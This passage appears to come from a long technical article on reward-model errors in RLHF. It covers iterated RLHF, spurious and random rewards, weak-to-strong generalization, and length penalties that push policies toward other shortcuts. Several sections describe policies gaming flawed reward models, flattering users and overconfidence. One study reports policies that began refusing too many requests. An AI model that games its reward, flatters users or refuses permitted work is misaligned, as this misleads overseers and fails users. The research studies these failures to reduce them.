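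OpenAI's fixes don't separate the causes either. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding assistant, it added an instruction not to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as PC Gamer quotes it. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped after OpenAI retired Nerdy, but they would have dropped even if the model hadn't changed, because two thirds of them were in Nerdy responses.

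### New labels in every round

Further rounds can also correct a reward model's errors if developers ask people to compare the policy's new answers, because the next reward model can then learn that people dislike the goblin metaphors. Reusing the answers as fine-tuning examples, by contrast, teaches the next model to imitate them, including the metaphors.

Gao and colleagues used their formula for gold reward under reinforcement learning to estimate how much this helps. Instead of moving the policy a distance $d$ against one reward model, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, developers move it $d/k$ against each of $k$ reward models and collect fresh labels before each round. One round gains $(d/k)\big(a - b\log(d/k)\big)$ of gold reward, so all $k$ rounds together gain

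$$R_k(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

The improvement over a single round is $b\,d\log k$. With the illustrative values $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.24$ used earlier, a single round peaks at $d = 4.5$, or 20 nats, with a gain of 1.08. Four rounds over the same total distance add $0.24 \times 4.5 \times \log 4 = 1.5$, which brings the total gain to about 2.6.

The formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Fresh labels don't change the term with $a$, so they don't recover the losses that Gao and colleagues attribute to noise in the reward model. The formula also can't hold for many rounds. If each round runs to its own peak, $k$ rounds gain $k$ times as much as one, so a hundred rounds would improve the answers by an implausible 108 standard deviations. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail after some number of rounds, but they didn't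 test how many.

### Four rounds in practice

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested repeated rounds of training directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, and optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every version with eight random seeds.

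Fresh labels helped considerably. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the base policy. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances, as long as each round restarted from the base policy. Training the proxy on the comparisons from all the rounds worked best, but training it only on the latest ones also prevented the collapse, so the benefit came not only from having more data. The comparisons also helped because they covered the kinds of answers the policy had started to write.

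The improvement began to level off after three rounds, well short of what the formula predicts for rounds that each run to their peak. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round. The researchers also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again as the policy got far from the base policy, and they did so fastest in the first round.

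Policies that restarted from the base policy improved every round. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, combining comparisons in the same way, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final policies led to steady improvement, but runs that had overoptimized badly didn't recover.

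The formula by Gao and colleagues adds up distances across rounds, which assumes that each round starts from the policy the previous round produced. The experiment closest to that assumption did worst, which Wolf and colleagues attribute to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. Their explanation fits the covariance rule. If 99% of answers mention a goblin, training has few goblin-free answers to reinforce, even if the reward model penalizes goblins.

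Restarting from the base policy works only if that policy is free of the problem. Wolf and colleagues used the same base policy in every round, which was fine-tuned before any optimization. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data already contained goblin metaphors from earlier models, so returning to its base policy would have brought some of them back.

Repeated rounds also may not settle on a stable reward model. Wolf and colleagues point to a convergence theorem that requires small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Optimization often violates this condition because it can turn a slight preference into a strong habit.

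Developers who can't afford new labels can still update the reward model by reweighting the comparisons they already have. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model several times on the original comparisons, giving more weight to those with answers that the current policy is likely to write. This made the reward model more accurate on the policy's current answers and led to a higher final reward than ordinary training. But reweighting can't add information that the comparisons lack. If none of them contains a goblin metaphor, the reward model can't learn from them whether people like goblin metaphors.

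Even fresh human labels might not have stopped the goblin metaphors. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the gold model's labels are correct by definition, but human labelers usually compare two answers at a time, and OpenAI says a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. A labeler who mildly enjoys each one would keep choosing it in every round, and each new reward model would learn to reward it. The problem was how often the goblins appeared, which OpenAI discovered by counting them across many conversations.

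## Reward errors that the policy ignores or benefits from

Most of the reward errors described so far grew during the policy's training. Others barely affect the policy, and a few help it improve. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference by following training's updates, whereas the covariance rule describes the optimum that training approaches. Their theory is the best argument that a policy can cancel a reward model's errors, although the same mechanism can also make errors worse.

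### Probability times advantage

Developers usually train policies with policy gradient methods, which change the network's weights in the direction that raises average reward fastest. Suppose that a policy gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to $e^{\ell(y)}$, where $\ell(y)$ is the answer's logit, and that different answers have no features in common. Then the logit changes at the rate

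$$\frac{d\ell_t(y)}{dt} = \pi_t(y)\,\big(r(y) - V_t\big),$$

where $V_t$ is the policy's average reward at time $t$. The difference in parentheses is the answer's advantage. An answer's logit rises if the answer scores above the current average, and it rises faster if the policy already gives that answer often. At the ideal optimum, by contrast, the change in an answer's logit depends only on its reward, so gradient updates favor common answers more than the covariance rule suggests.

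Reward errors on improbable answers therefore do little harm. Suppose the average reward is 0 and the reward model mistakenly gives the top score of 1 to explanations of red leaves written as sea shanties. If the base policy writes one in a million answers that way, their logit rises at a rate of 0.000001. The logit of a good answer with a probability of 10% and an advantage of 0.5 rises 50,000 times as fast.

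This might seem obvious, because a policy that never samples a shanty can't learn from its score. But Shang and colleagues prove that it holds even for exact gradients, which take every possible answer into account. If the misjudged answers start with a total probability of at most

$$\frac{2\,\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}},$$

then up to time $T$, training on the flawed reward and training on the true one give policies whose probabilities for any set of answers differ by at most $\epsilon$. Here $\Delta$ is the largest error in the reward and $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector.

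The guarantee covers only short training runs. With $B = 1$, $\Delta = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it applies at $T = 1$ only if the misjudged answers have a total probability of at most about one in two million, and each further unit of time divides that limit by 22,000. One unit is brief: the logit of an answer with a probability of 50% and an advantage of 1 rises by only about 0.5 in that time. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that the policy eventually finds the shanties in a long run.

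Errors also tend to be harmless if the answer still scores below average. Suppose a flattering answer with the wrong chemistry deserves −1 and the reward model gives it −0.3. If the average reward is 0, the answer still loses probability, but more slowly. It stays below average because exact gradient updates never lower the average reward. The main exceptions are answers that deserve the top score, which the policy then fails to learn, and answers that share features with high-scoring ones, which can gain probability along with them.

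If this explanation is right, undeserved high scores should do more damage than undeserved low ones. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found this pattern in a different setting, where a vision-language model rewarded agents for following instructions. Rewards given by mistake reduced the agents' final scores more than rewards withheld by mistake.

### When a low score helps

Scoring an answer too low can speed up learning. In an example by Shang and colleagues, the best of five answers has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and the other three have −1. The policy initially gives the mediocre answer 50% of the time and the best one 5%. The table shows how fast each answer's logit changes at the start, both with the true rewards and with a reward that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1.

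| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Change in logit | Flawed reward | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | +0.05 | 1 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Each of three bad answers | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre answer's logit rises eight times as fast as the best one's, and the best answer's probability falls at first. As the policy concentrates on the mediocre answer, the average reward approaches 0.8. The best answer then has an advantage of only 0.2 and a very small probability, so training almost stops. With the flawed reward, only the best answer's logit rises, so the policy moves to it without first concentrating on the mediocre answer.

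Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. If the best answer starts with probability $p$, reaching it takes time at least proportional to $p^{-14/13}$ with the true reward and at most proportional to $p^{-1}$ with the flawed one. The ratio between these bounds grows by a factor of only 1.4 when $p$ falls a hundredfold, but the real delay may be longer than these bounds imply. In their simulations, lowering $p$ from 15% to 5% made the delay longer.

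The ideal optimum has no such delay, because optimizing the true reward always raises the odds of the best answer relative to the mediocre one. The delay comes from the extra factor of probability in the updates.

Giving mediocre answers a low score can help or hurt a real language model, depending on how similar they are to the best answers. Shang and colleagues show that if the best answer and a mediocre one have opposed features, the mediocre one delays training further and may prevent the policy from ever reaching the best one. If the two are very similar, rewarding the mediocre answer may be necessary. A correct but incomplete explanation of red leaves probably has a lot in common with a complete one, so giving it a low score could make the complete one harder to learn.

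The same example shows how updates can compound an error. Suppose the answer in the second row is really flattery that deserves −1, but the reward model gives it 0.8. The reward model still ranks the best answer first, so comparing those two answers would not reveal the error. Yet the policy gives mostly flattery for a long time, because flattery was common at the start and scores well above average.

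This could also delay the reversal in the earlier example, where half of the answers contained compliments and scored 1, while 0.5% were exceptionally clear and scored 5. If we treat each group as a single answer, gradient updates initially raise the logit of the complimenting answers about eleven times as fast as that of the exceptionally clear ones.

The proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients, and a policy whose logits are a linear function of fixed features. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, estimates gradients from a few sampled answers, and learns its own features. The proofs also leave out the KL penalty, so the experiments below are a better guide to how much the theory matters in practice.

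### Half credit for half the task

Shang and colleagues tested the effect of mediocre answers on Qwen3-1.7B by adding two formatting constraints to ordinary prompts. In one pair, the answer had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. An answer was correct only if it met both constraints. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave one point for meeting both and nothing otherwise.

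When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, half credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while with the all-or-nothing reward it could learn both. When it initially met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. Experiments with Llama-3.2-3B and OLMo-2-1B gave similar results.

As a made-up example, suppose that the model meets the easy constraint 40% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time, independently. It then meets both in 0.8% of its answers and only the easy one in 39.2%. With half credit, the average reward is 0.21. If each group again counts as a single answer, the logit for meeting only the easy constraint rises at a rate of $0.392 \times 0.29 = 0.114$, and the logit for meeting both rises at $0.008 \times 0.79 = 0.006$. The two constraints earn equal credit, but the early updates almost entirely reinforce meeting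 the easy one. With the all-or-nothing reward, only answers that meet both constraints score above average.

But the all-or-nothing reward is unreliable, because the policy learns nothing from it until it happens to produce a fully correct answer. Shang and colleagues sampled 96 answers per prompt. With the numbers above, 54% of such sets would contain a fully correct answer, but if the model met both constraints in only 0.1% of its answers, 9% would. In the Qwen3 experiment where the model could learn both constraints from the all-or-nothing reward, it did so in only about half of the runs and learned neither constraint in the others.

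The starting probabilities don't fully predict the result either. With some other pairs of constraints, Qwen3 learned both quickly from half credit even though one was much easier at the start. All-or-nothing reward sometimes failed on these pairs, often because the model almost never met both constraints at first. Shang and colleagues cite other work in which switching from partial credit to all-or-nothing reward did better than using all-or-nothing reward throughout.

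### Predicting which reward model will work

If many reward errors are harmless, a reward model's accuracy shouldn't predict very well the quality of the policy trained on it. Ordinary ranking accuracy counts an error whenever the reward model scores a worse answer above a better one. Shang and colleagues defined a harm-aware version that doesn't count the error if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average for that prompt.

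They tested both measures by training four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, with three runs per combination. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better than the other measure with the policies' gains in gold reward, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it usually lost less of the possible gain. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

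The results give less support to the idea that errors on improbable answers don't matter, because giving such answers less weight in the accuracy measures didn't consistently improve the predictions. Harm-aware accuracy also added almost nothing for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, because few of the worse answers scored below that policy's average. Accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark was a worse guide than accuracy on the training prompts, and it correlated negatively with the gains.

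The table shows the gain in gold reward for four of the 13 reward models. Ranking accuracy comes from the training prompts.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Llama 3B | Llama 1B | OLMo 1B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 3B | 85.0% | +0.37 | +0.46 | +0.22 | +2.26 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 82.8% | +0.22 | −1.95 | +0.28 | −0.97 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 79.6% | +0.24 | +0.36 | +0.21 | +2.18 |
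| RM-Gemma, 2B | 77.8% | +0.33 | +0.40 | +0.28 | +2.01 |

Of the 13 reward models, InternLM2 improved OLMo the most, but it made Llama 1B and Qwen3 much worse. A GPT model that compared answers from before and after training preferred the trained Llama 1B's answers only 0.9% of the time. Since the reward model was the same in each case, whether its errors mattered must have depended on the policy. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict Llama 1B's collapse, because InternLM2's score was nearly the same for Llama 1B (85.0%) as for OLMo (85.4%).

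Some of the other differences may come from the gold model. RM-Gemma had the lowest RewardBench 2 score of the reward models with one listed, yet it beat the top-scoring Skywork model for three of the four policies. When Shang and colleagues used that Skywork model as the gold model for Llama 1B, RM-Gemma's gain was the smallest except for InternLM2's.

### Random and wrong rewards

The policy's contribution is clearest when the reward contains no information about quality. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained language models on math problems with several such rewards. They used GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. Rewarding correct answers raised this by 29.1 percentage points, compared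 with 21.4 points for rewarding answers at random and 24.1 points for rewarding answers that matched a common wrong answer.

The model may have learned something from the wrong answers, because many were close to the right ones and it had to produce a readable final answer to match them. It can't learn this way from a reward assigned by coin flip, which doesn't covary with any feature of the answers, so the covariance rule predicts no change.

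Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write code. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. Its solutions were right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points. Rewarding any answer in the required format raised it by 13.8 points, but this gain disappeared when the researchers rewarded only answers without Python.

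Policies without a useful habit like this gained little. Random and wrong rewards generally left Llama and OLMo models no better or made them worse. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its solutions but did better without it. The model got worse when trained on the format reward alone, and improved by 8.9 points when the reward also required answers without Python. A meaningless reward can therefore help or harm a policy, depending on whether the habit it most easily strengthens is a good one.

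Researchers disagree about why random rewards strengthen habits. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can raise a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%, so clipping may favor what the policy already does. When they removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains, although some runs improved by chance.

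Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the opposite. In their runs with the same model, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its contribution to an update is at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the update. This calculation is a weaker objection than the conflicting experiments, because the rest of the update averages out to about zero under random rewards, while a small consistent bias from clipping could build up over many updates.

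Another criticism is that the model may have seen the benchmark's problems during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) retested random and deliberately inverted rewards, and found substantial contamination of MATH-500 in the Qwen models. On this view, the training mostly helped the model recall answers. Shao and colleagues' results partly support this. On a 2025 competition held after the models' training data ended, rewards not based on correct answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorized answers and looks for the layers that retrieve them. But its evidence depends on the assumption that problems the model got wrong before training and right afterward were leaked.

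The reported starting accuracy may also have been below Qwen's real ability. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared several papers' baseline scores, including those in *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results and found discrepancies. If the original test prompt lowered Qwen's score, part of the gain could come from learning to handle the prompt. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the model is very sensitive to prompts, and even meaningless placeholder text sometimes raised its initial score. Oertell and colleagues (2025), cited by Chen and colleagues, found no consistent benefit from random rewards.

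Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't be the whole explanation. Random rewards raised the accuracy of a distilled Llama model from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, but didn't help the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B nearly as much, even though that model may also have seen the benchmark. They conclude that random rewards help policies that are already strong relative to their training data. However, the original Llama model and the teacher used to distill it also show signs of contamination, so the comparison doesn't rule out memorization.

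Their theory also explains less than it seems to. Suppose that $n_c$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct. They calculate that random rewards cost the correct answers an average of

$$\frac{n_c\,(G - n_c)}{G}$$

points of advantage compared with accurate rewards. With 16 answers, this is 4 points if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But accurate rewards would give the correct answers exactly this much advantage in total, so random rewards leave them with zero on average whatever the policy's strength. A strong policy loses less because it had less to gain. This may explain why its training is more stable, but not why it improves.

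Shao and colleagues say in the abstract of a February 2026 revision that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models don't reflect real improvements in capability. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that policies can learn mathematics from bad rewards, but much better evidence that a policy's behavior can change a lot even when the reward is unbiased.

### Students that correct their teachers

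A model can also do better than the model that supervises it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small language model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model, called the student, recovered:

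$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}},$$

where the ceiling is the larger model's performance after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a loss term that encouraged the student to make confident predictions even when it disagreed with the teacher raised this to nearly 80%. But students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT answers. That task is the first stage of RLHF, so this result gives less reason to hope that a capable reward model will correct its labelers' mistakes by itself.

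These students learned by imitation, which is safer than maximizing a score because the student doesn't choose its examples and gains nothing by finding the teacher's errors. If the teacher mislabels 30% of examples at random, the student can't predict which ones, so the easiest pattern to learn may be the correct one. But a policy chooses its own answers, and training makes the ones that the reward model overrates more likely.

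Suppose a teacher assigns 60% probability to a wrong answer and 40% to the right one. A student that imitates the teacher perfectly also gives the wrong answer 60% of the time. Now suppose the log of the teacher's probability is the reward for a policy that starts out giving the two answers equally often. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05, the optimal policy gives the wrong answer 99.97% of the time.

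Imitation can still pass on systematic errors. If the teacher always prefers answers with compliments, a student can learn that rule as easily as the correct one. Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may understate this problem, because their students may have lacked the features needed to imitate a small model's mistakes. Future models, trained on a great deal of human writing, will probably represent human errors well, so they could learn to reproduce them.

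Later work suggests that a student corrects more of its teacher's errors when the two differ. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gains to the student combining its own knowledge with different knowledge from its teacher. This could explain how a student with 60% accuracy reaches 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds that a student picks up less error from a teacher that relies on shortcuts when the two represent the relevant features differently.

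Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, extend this idea to reinforcement learning. They argue that a policy and the model that checks its reasoning won't fail together unless their shortcuts are perfectly aligned. They don't prove this, and it seems too optimistic. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, the four evaluators came from different model families, but the policy still found phrases that most of them accepted.

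## Penalizing one shortcut and moving the policy to another

Some reward errors do little harm because the policy has an easier way to raise its score. If developers correct the reward to remove that easier way, the remaining errors can do more harm. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study what they call bias substitution, in which a correction makes a policy rely less on one shortcut, such as length, but more on another.

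### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork V2 as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and trained four policies with different random seeds at each setting. Afterward, they tested the policies on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and open-ended questions from TriviaQA. On the open-ended questions, each policy also had to state how likely its answer was to be right.

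| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-ended accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

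Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed the same as before training, so ordinary RLHF didn't cause the damage. With the strongest penalty, stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. The chance that a right answer got a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

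The policies became overconfident mostly because they got more questions wrong. The gap between average confidence and accuracy was 19 percentage points larger with the strongest penalty than with no penalty, and 15 of those points came from lower accuracy. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain because the 95% interval for the 41% figure runs from 29% to 52%.

The strongest penalty, 8 points, also did more than cancel the reward model's bias toward length, because it made answers 22 tokens shorter than before training. That bias was mild, since scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with length among answers to the same prompt, and training without a penalty added just 12 tokens. The 4-point penalty brought answers back to about their original length, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from noise. Clear harm appeared only with the 8-point penalty.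 The experiment is therefore better evidence about pushing hard for short answers than about canceling a mild preference for long ones.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removed hedges, which reward models already tend to score low. They didn't count hedges or refusals, or test whether this reward model gave higher scores to confident answers from the trained policies. Their suggestion would explain the rise in confidence better than the loss of accuracy, because a policy could drop its hedges without changing its answers.

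Miao and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, trained three other language models with the same kind of length penalty. Win rates still declined late in training, and the policies began to refuse too many requests. This also looks like substitution, but they showed the excessive refusals through examples and didn't compare them with the refusals of a policy trained without the penalty.

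### Why other features change

The covariance rule explains how a penalty on one feature can change another. Suppose that developers subtract $\alpha$ points per unit of length $s$, and that the KL penalty coefficient is $\lambda$. If the features and the score are normally distributed among the base policy's answers, the penalty changes the average of any other feature $g$ by

$$-\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g, s).$$

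A length penalty makes features associated with short answers more common and those associated with long answers less common. Hedging takes extra words, so the penalty discourages it directly. In the experiment, the strongest penalty subtracted 0.8 points for a ten-token hedge. With the experiment's KL coefficient of 0.02, the optimal policy would almost never hedge, though the trained policy was probably still far from that after 600 steps.

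Length is also correlated with sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts about conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for differences between models and prompts. A length penalty could therefore encourage models to endorse such behavior. The training experiment measured a different kind of sycophancy, abandoning correct answers, which the policies didn't do significantly more often under the penalty.

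The researchers describe substitution as redirecting optimization pressure, but the total pressure is fixed only if training stops at a fixed KL divergence. Suppose the score is $0.8q + 0.4s + 0.4c$, where quality $q$, length $s$ and confidence $c$ are independent and have equal variance. If training stops at a KL divergence of 2 nats, removing the reward for length raises the gain in confidence from 0.82 to 0.89 standard deviations and the gain in quality from 1.63 to 1.79. If the KL coefficient is fixed instead, neither gain changes. Removing a shortcut can therefore increase quality as well as the use of another shortcut.

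Penalizing one shortcut may increase a policy's use of other shortcuts more than it improves quality, because they are easier to produce. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes this argument about features such as verbosity and deferential formatting, which take less work than better reasoning. Similarly, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found that training an image classifier not to use one shortcut could make it rely more on another.

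### Corrections that hold only on the audit set

Developers often estimate a correction from an audit set, a fixed collection of answers used to measure the reward model's biases. In the version that Lamparth and colleagues analyze, a linear regression estimates how many points each feature adds to the score. Subtracting the length coefficient times the answer's length from the score makes its measured reliance on length exactly zero on that audit set, so checking the same answers again will always show success.

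The estimate can be wrong for answers the policy writes later. Suppose a reward model adds 0.02 points per word up to 200 words and nothing after that. An audit set of answers of 100 to 200 words gives the right coefficient for that range. But if the policy writes a 300-word answer, the correction subtracts 2 more points from it than from a 200-word answer, although the reward model gave both the same length bonus. The longer answer loses those points even if its extra 100 words are useful.

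The choice of audit set can reverse the direction of the correction. In a simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, the reward model gave high scores to both very short and very long answers. Auditing on answers of typical length led to a penalty on length, which lowered gold reward by 0.10, while auditing on much shorter answers led to a bonus for length, which raised gold reward by 0.14.

The training experiment doesn't test this part of the argument, because the researchers chose the penalties by hand.

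### What an audit set can't distinguish

Lamparth and colleagues judge a correction by comparing the policy trained with it to the policy trained without it. A correction succeeds if gold reward rises and no other shortcut changes. It is a mixed success if gold reward rises but another shortcut changes too. It causes substitution if another shortcut changes and gold reward falls or stays the same. It overcorrects if gold reward falls while the other shortcuts stay the same, perhaps because the correction also removed a reward for useful detail. It has no effect if neither gold reward nor the other shortcuts change.

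They prove that no score calculated only from the audit set can reliably distinguish these outcomes, even if it uses the original reward, the corrected reward, every measured feature and the gold reward of each audit answer. Accuracy on benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench is one such score.

Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the audit set fixed and changes only the base policy. The table shows a version in which the reward is the sum of quality, length and confidence, each with standard deviation 1. The correction removes the reward for length, and the KL coefficient is 1.

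| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in gold reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Mixed success |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

All five rows use the same audit answers and scores, so their audit results are identical. The outcome depends on correlations among the base policy's answers, which the audit set doesn't contain.

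In the original proof, the other shortcut is positively correlated with length, so it becomes less common after the correction. The researchers still call this substitution because their definition counts a change in either direction. A policy that uses less of both shortcuts but loses some quality would therefore get the same label as one that swaps length for confidence. Anyone using these labels should also report whether each feature increased or decreased.

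The theorem requires the audit answers to come from a different distribution than the base policy's. If they come from the base policy, developers who know $\lambda$ can weight each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ to estimate how the optimized policy would behave. This works poorly when the optimized policy favors answers that the base policy rarely writes, which is common under strong optimization.

The theorem also shows only that an audit score can mislead, not how often. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimized a policy against each. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the policies' results under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Audit scores are therefore useful for choosing between reward models, but they can't prove that a correction worked.

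Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. If a correction halves all the differences between scores, every answer keeps its rank, but the best possible policy changes as if developers had doubled the KL coefficient. The correction could then appear to reduce a shortcut when it has only weakened optimization. Reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction would reveal the change in scale.

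A matching positive theorem shows that developers can identify the outcome correctly if they have answers from both optimized policies, know the gold reward of those answers, and track every other shortcut they care about. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by those averages. The conditions are hard to meet because nobody has a perfect gold reward or a complete list of shortcuts.

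### Two length corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections for length bias on the five reward models from the earlier comparison of verbose math solutions. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. Fein and colleagues find a direction in the reward model's activations that separates long answers from short ones to the same prompt, then remove it. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each of 512 open-ended prompts.

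The table gives the correlation between length and score within a prompt. It also shows how often a judge preferred the answer chosen with the correction to the one chosen without it, after adjusting for length.

| Reward model | Correlation, original | After curve | After activation removal | Win rate, curve | Win rate, activation removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
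| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | +0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |

The curve is the correction mentioned earlier that nearly eliminated the pooled correlation but not the one within prompts. Within prompts, it turned a mild preference for long answers into a preference for short ones in all three Skywork models. On math problems, it instead made all four newer reward models favor longer solutions, more strongly than any of them had favored or penalized length before. The AllenAI model's accuracy in picking correct solutions fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

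Removing the activation direction worked better, although Fein and Lamparth had helped develop that method. On the open-ended prompts, it brought the correlation with length closer to zero in all five models and improved the chosen answers in four. In the AllenAI model, it nearly eliminated the correlation but made the chosen answers worse, with the lowest win rate in the table.

Most of these differences are small, and best-of-n is a weaker test than training a policy. The researchers also didn't measure confidence or sycophancy in the chosen answers, so they can't tell whether the failures were substitution or overcorrection.

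### Thirty papers without the necessary evidence

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on reducing biases in preference learning, including several discussed earlier. None reported enough to establish a clean success. In five, gold reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of those the evidence comes only from the best-of-n test above. Twelve reported better policies but didn't track enough other shortcuts. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate how the correction affected the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the optimized policy's answers.

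One of the failures was Singhal and colleagues' length-balancing experiment. Balancing worked fairly well on Stack, but on WebGPT it cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, simulated annotators preferred the resulting policy to the ordinary one only 44% of the time.

The survey's standard is strict, and a correction can help without meeting it. In *Loose Lips Sink Ships* (2023), Shen, Zheng and colleagues trained a policy with a length-corrected reward model. Human judges preferred its answers to the ordinary policy's 57% of the time, counting each tie as half a win, and the answers were also shorter. This is good evidence that the correction helped overall, even if some other shortcut grew.

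### Exploits with a shared representation

Reducing one shortcut can also reduce another. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to exploit a reward model while a classifier learned to detect the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. They then trained a new policy and reduced its reward whenever the classifier flagged a likely exploit.

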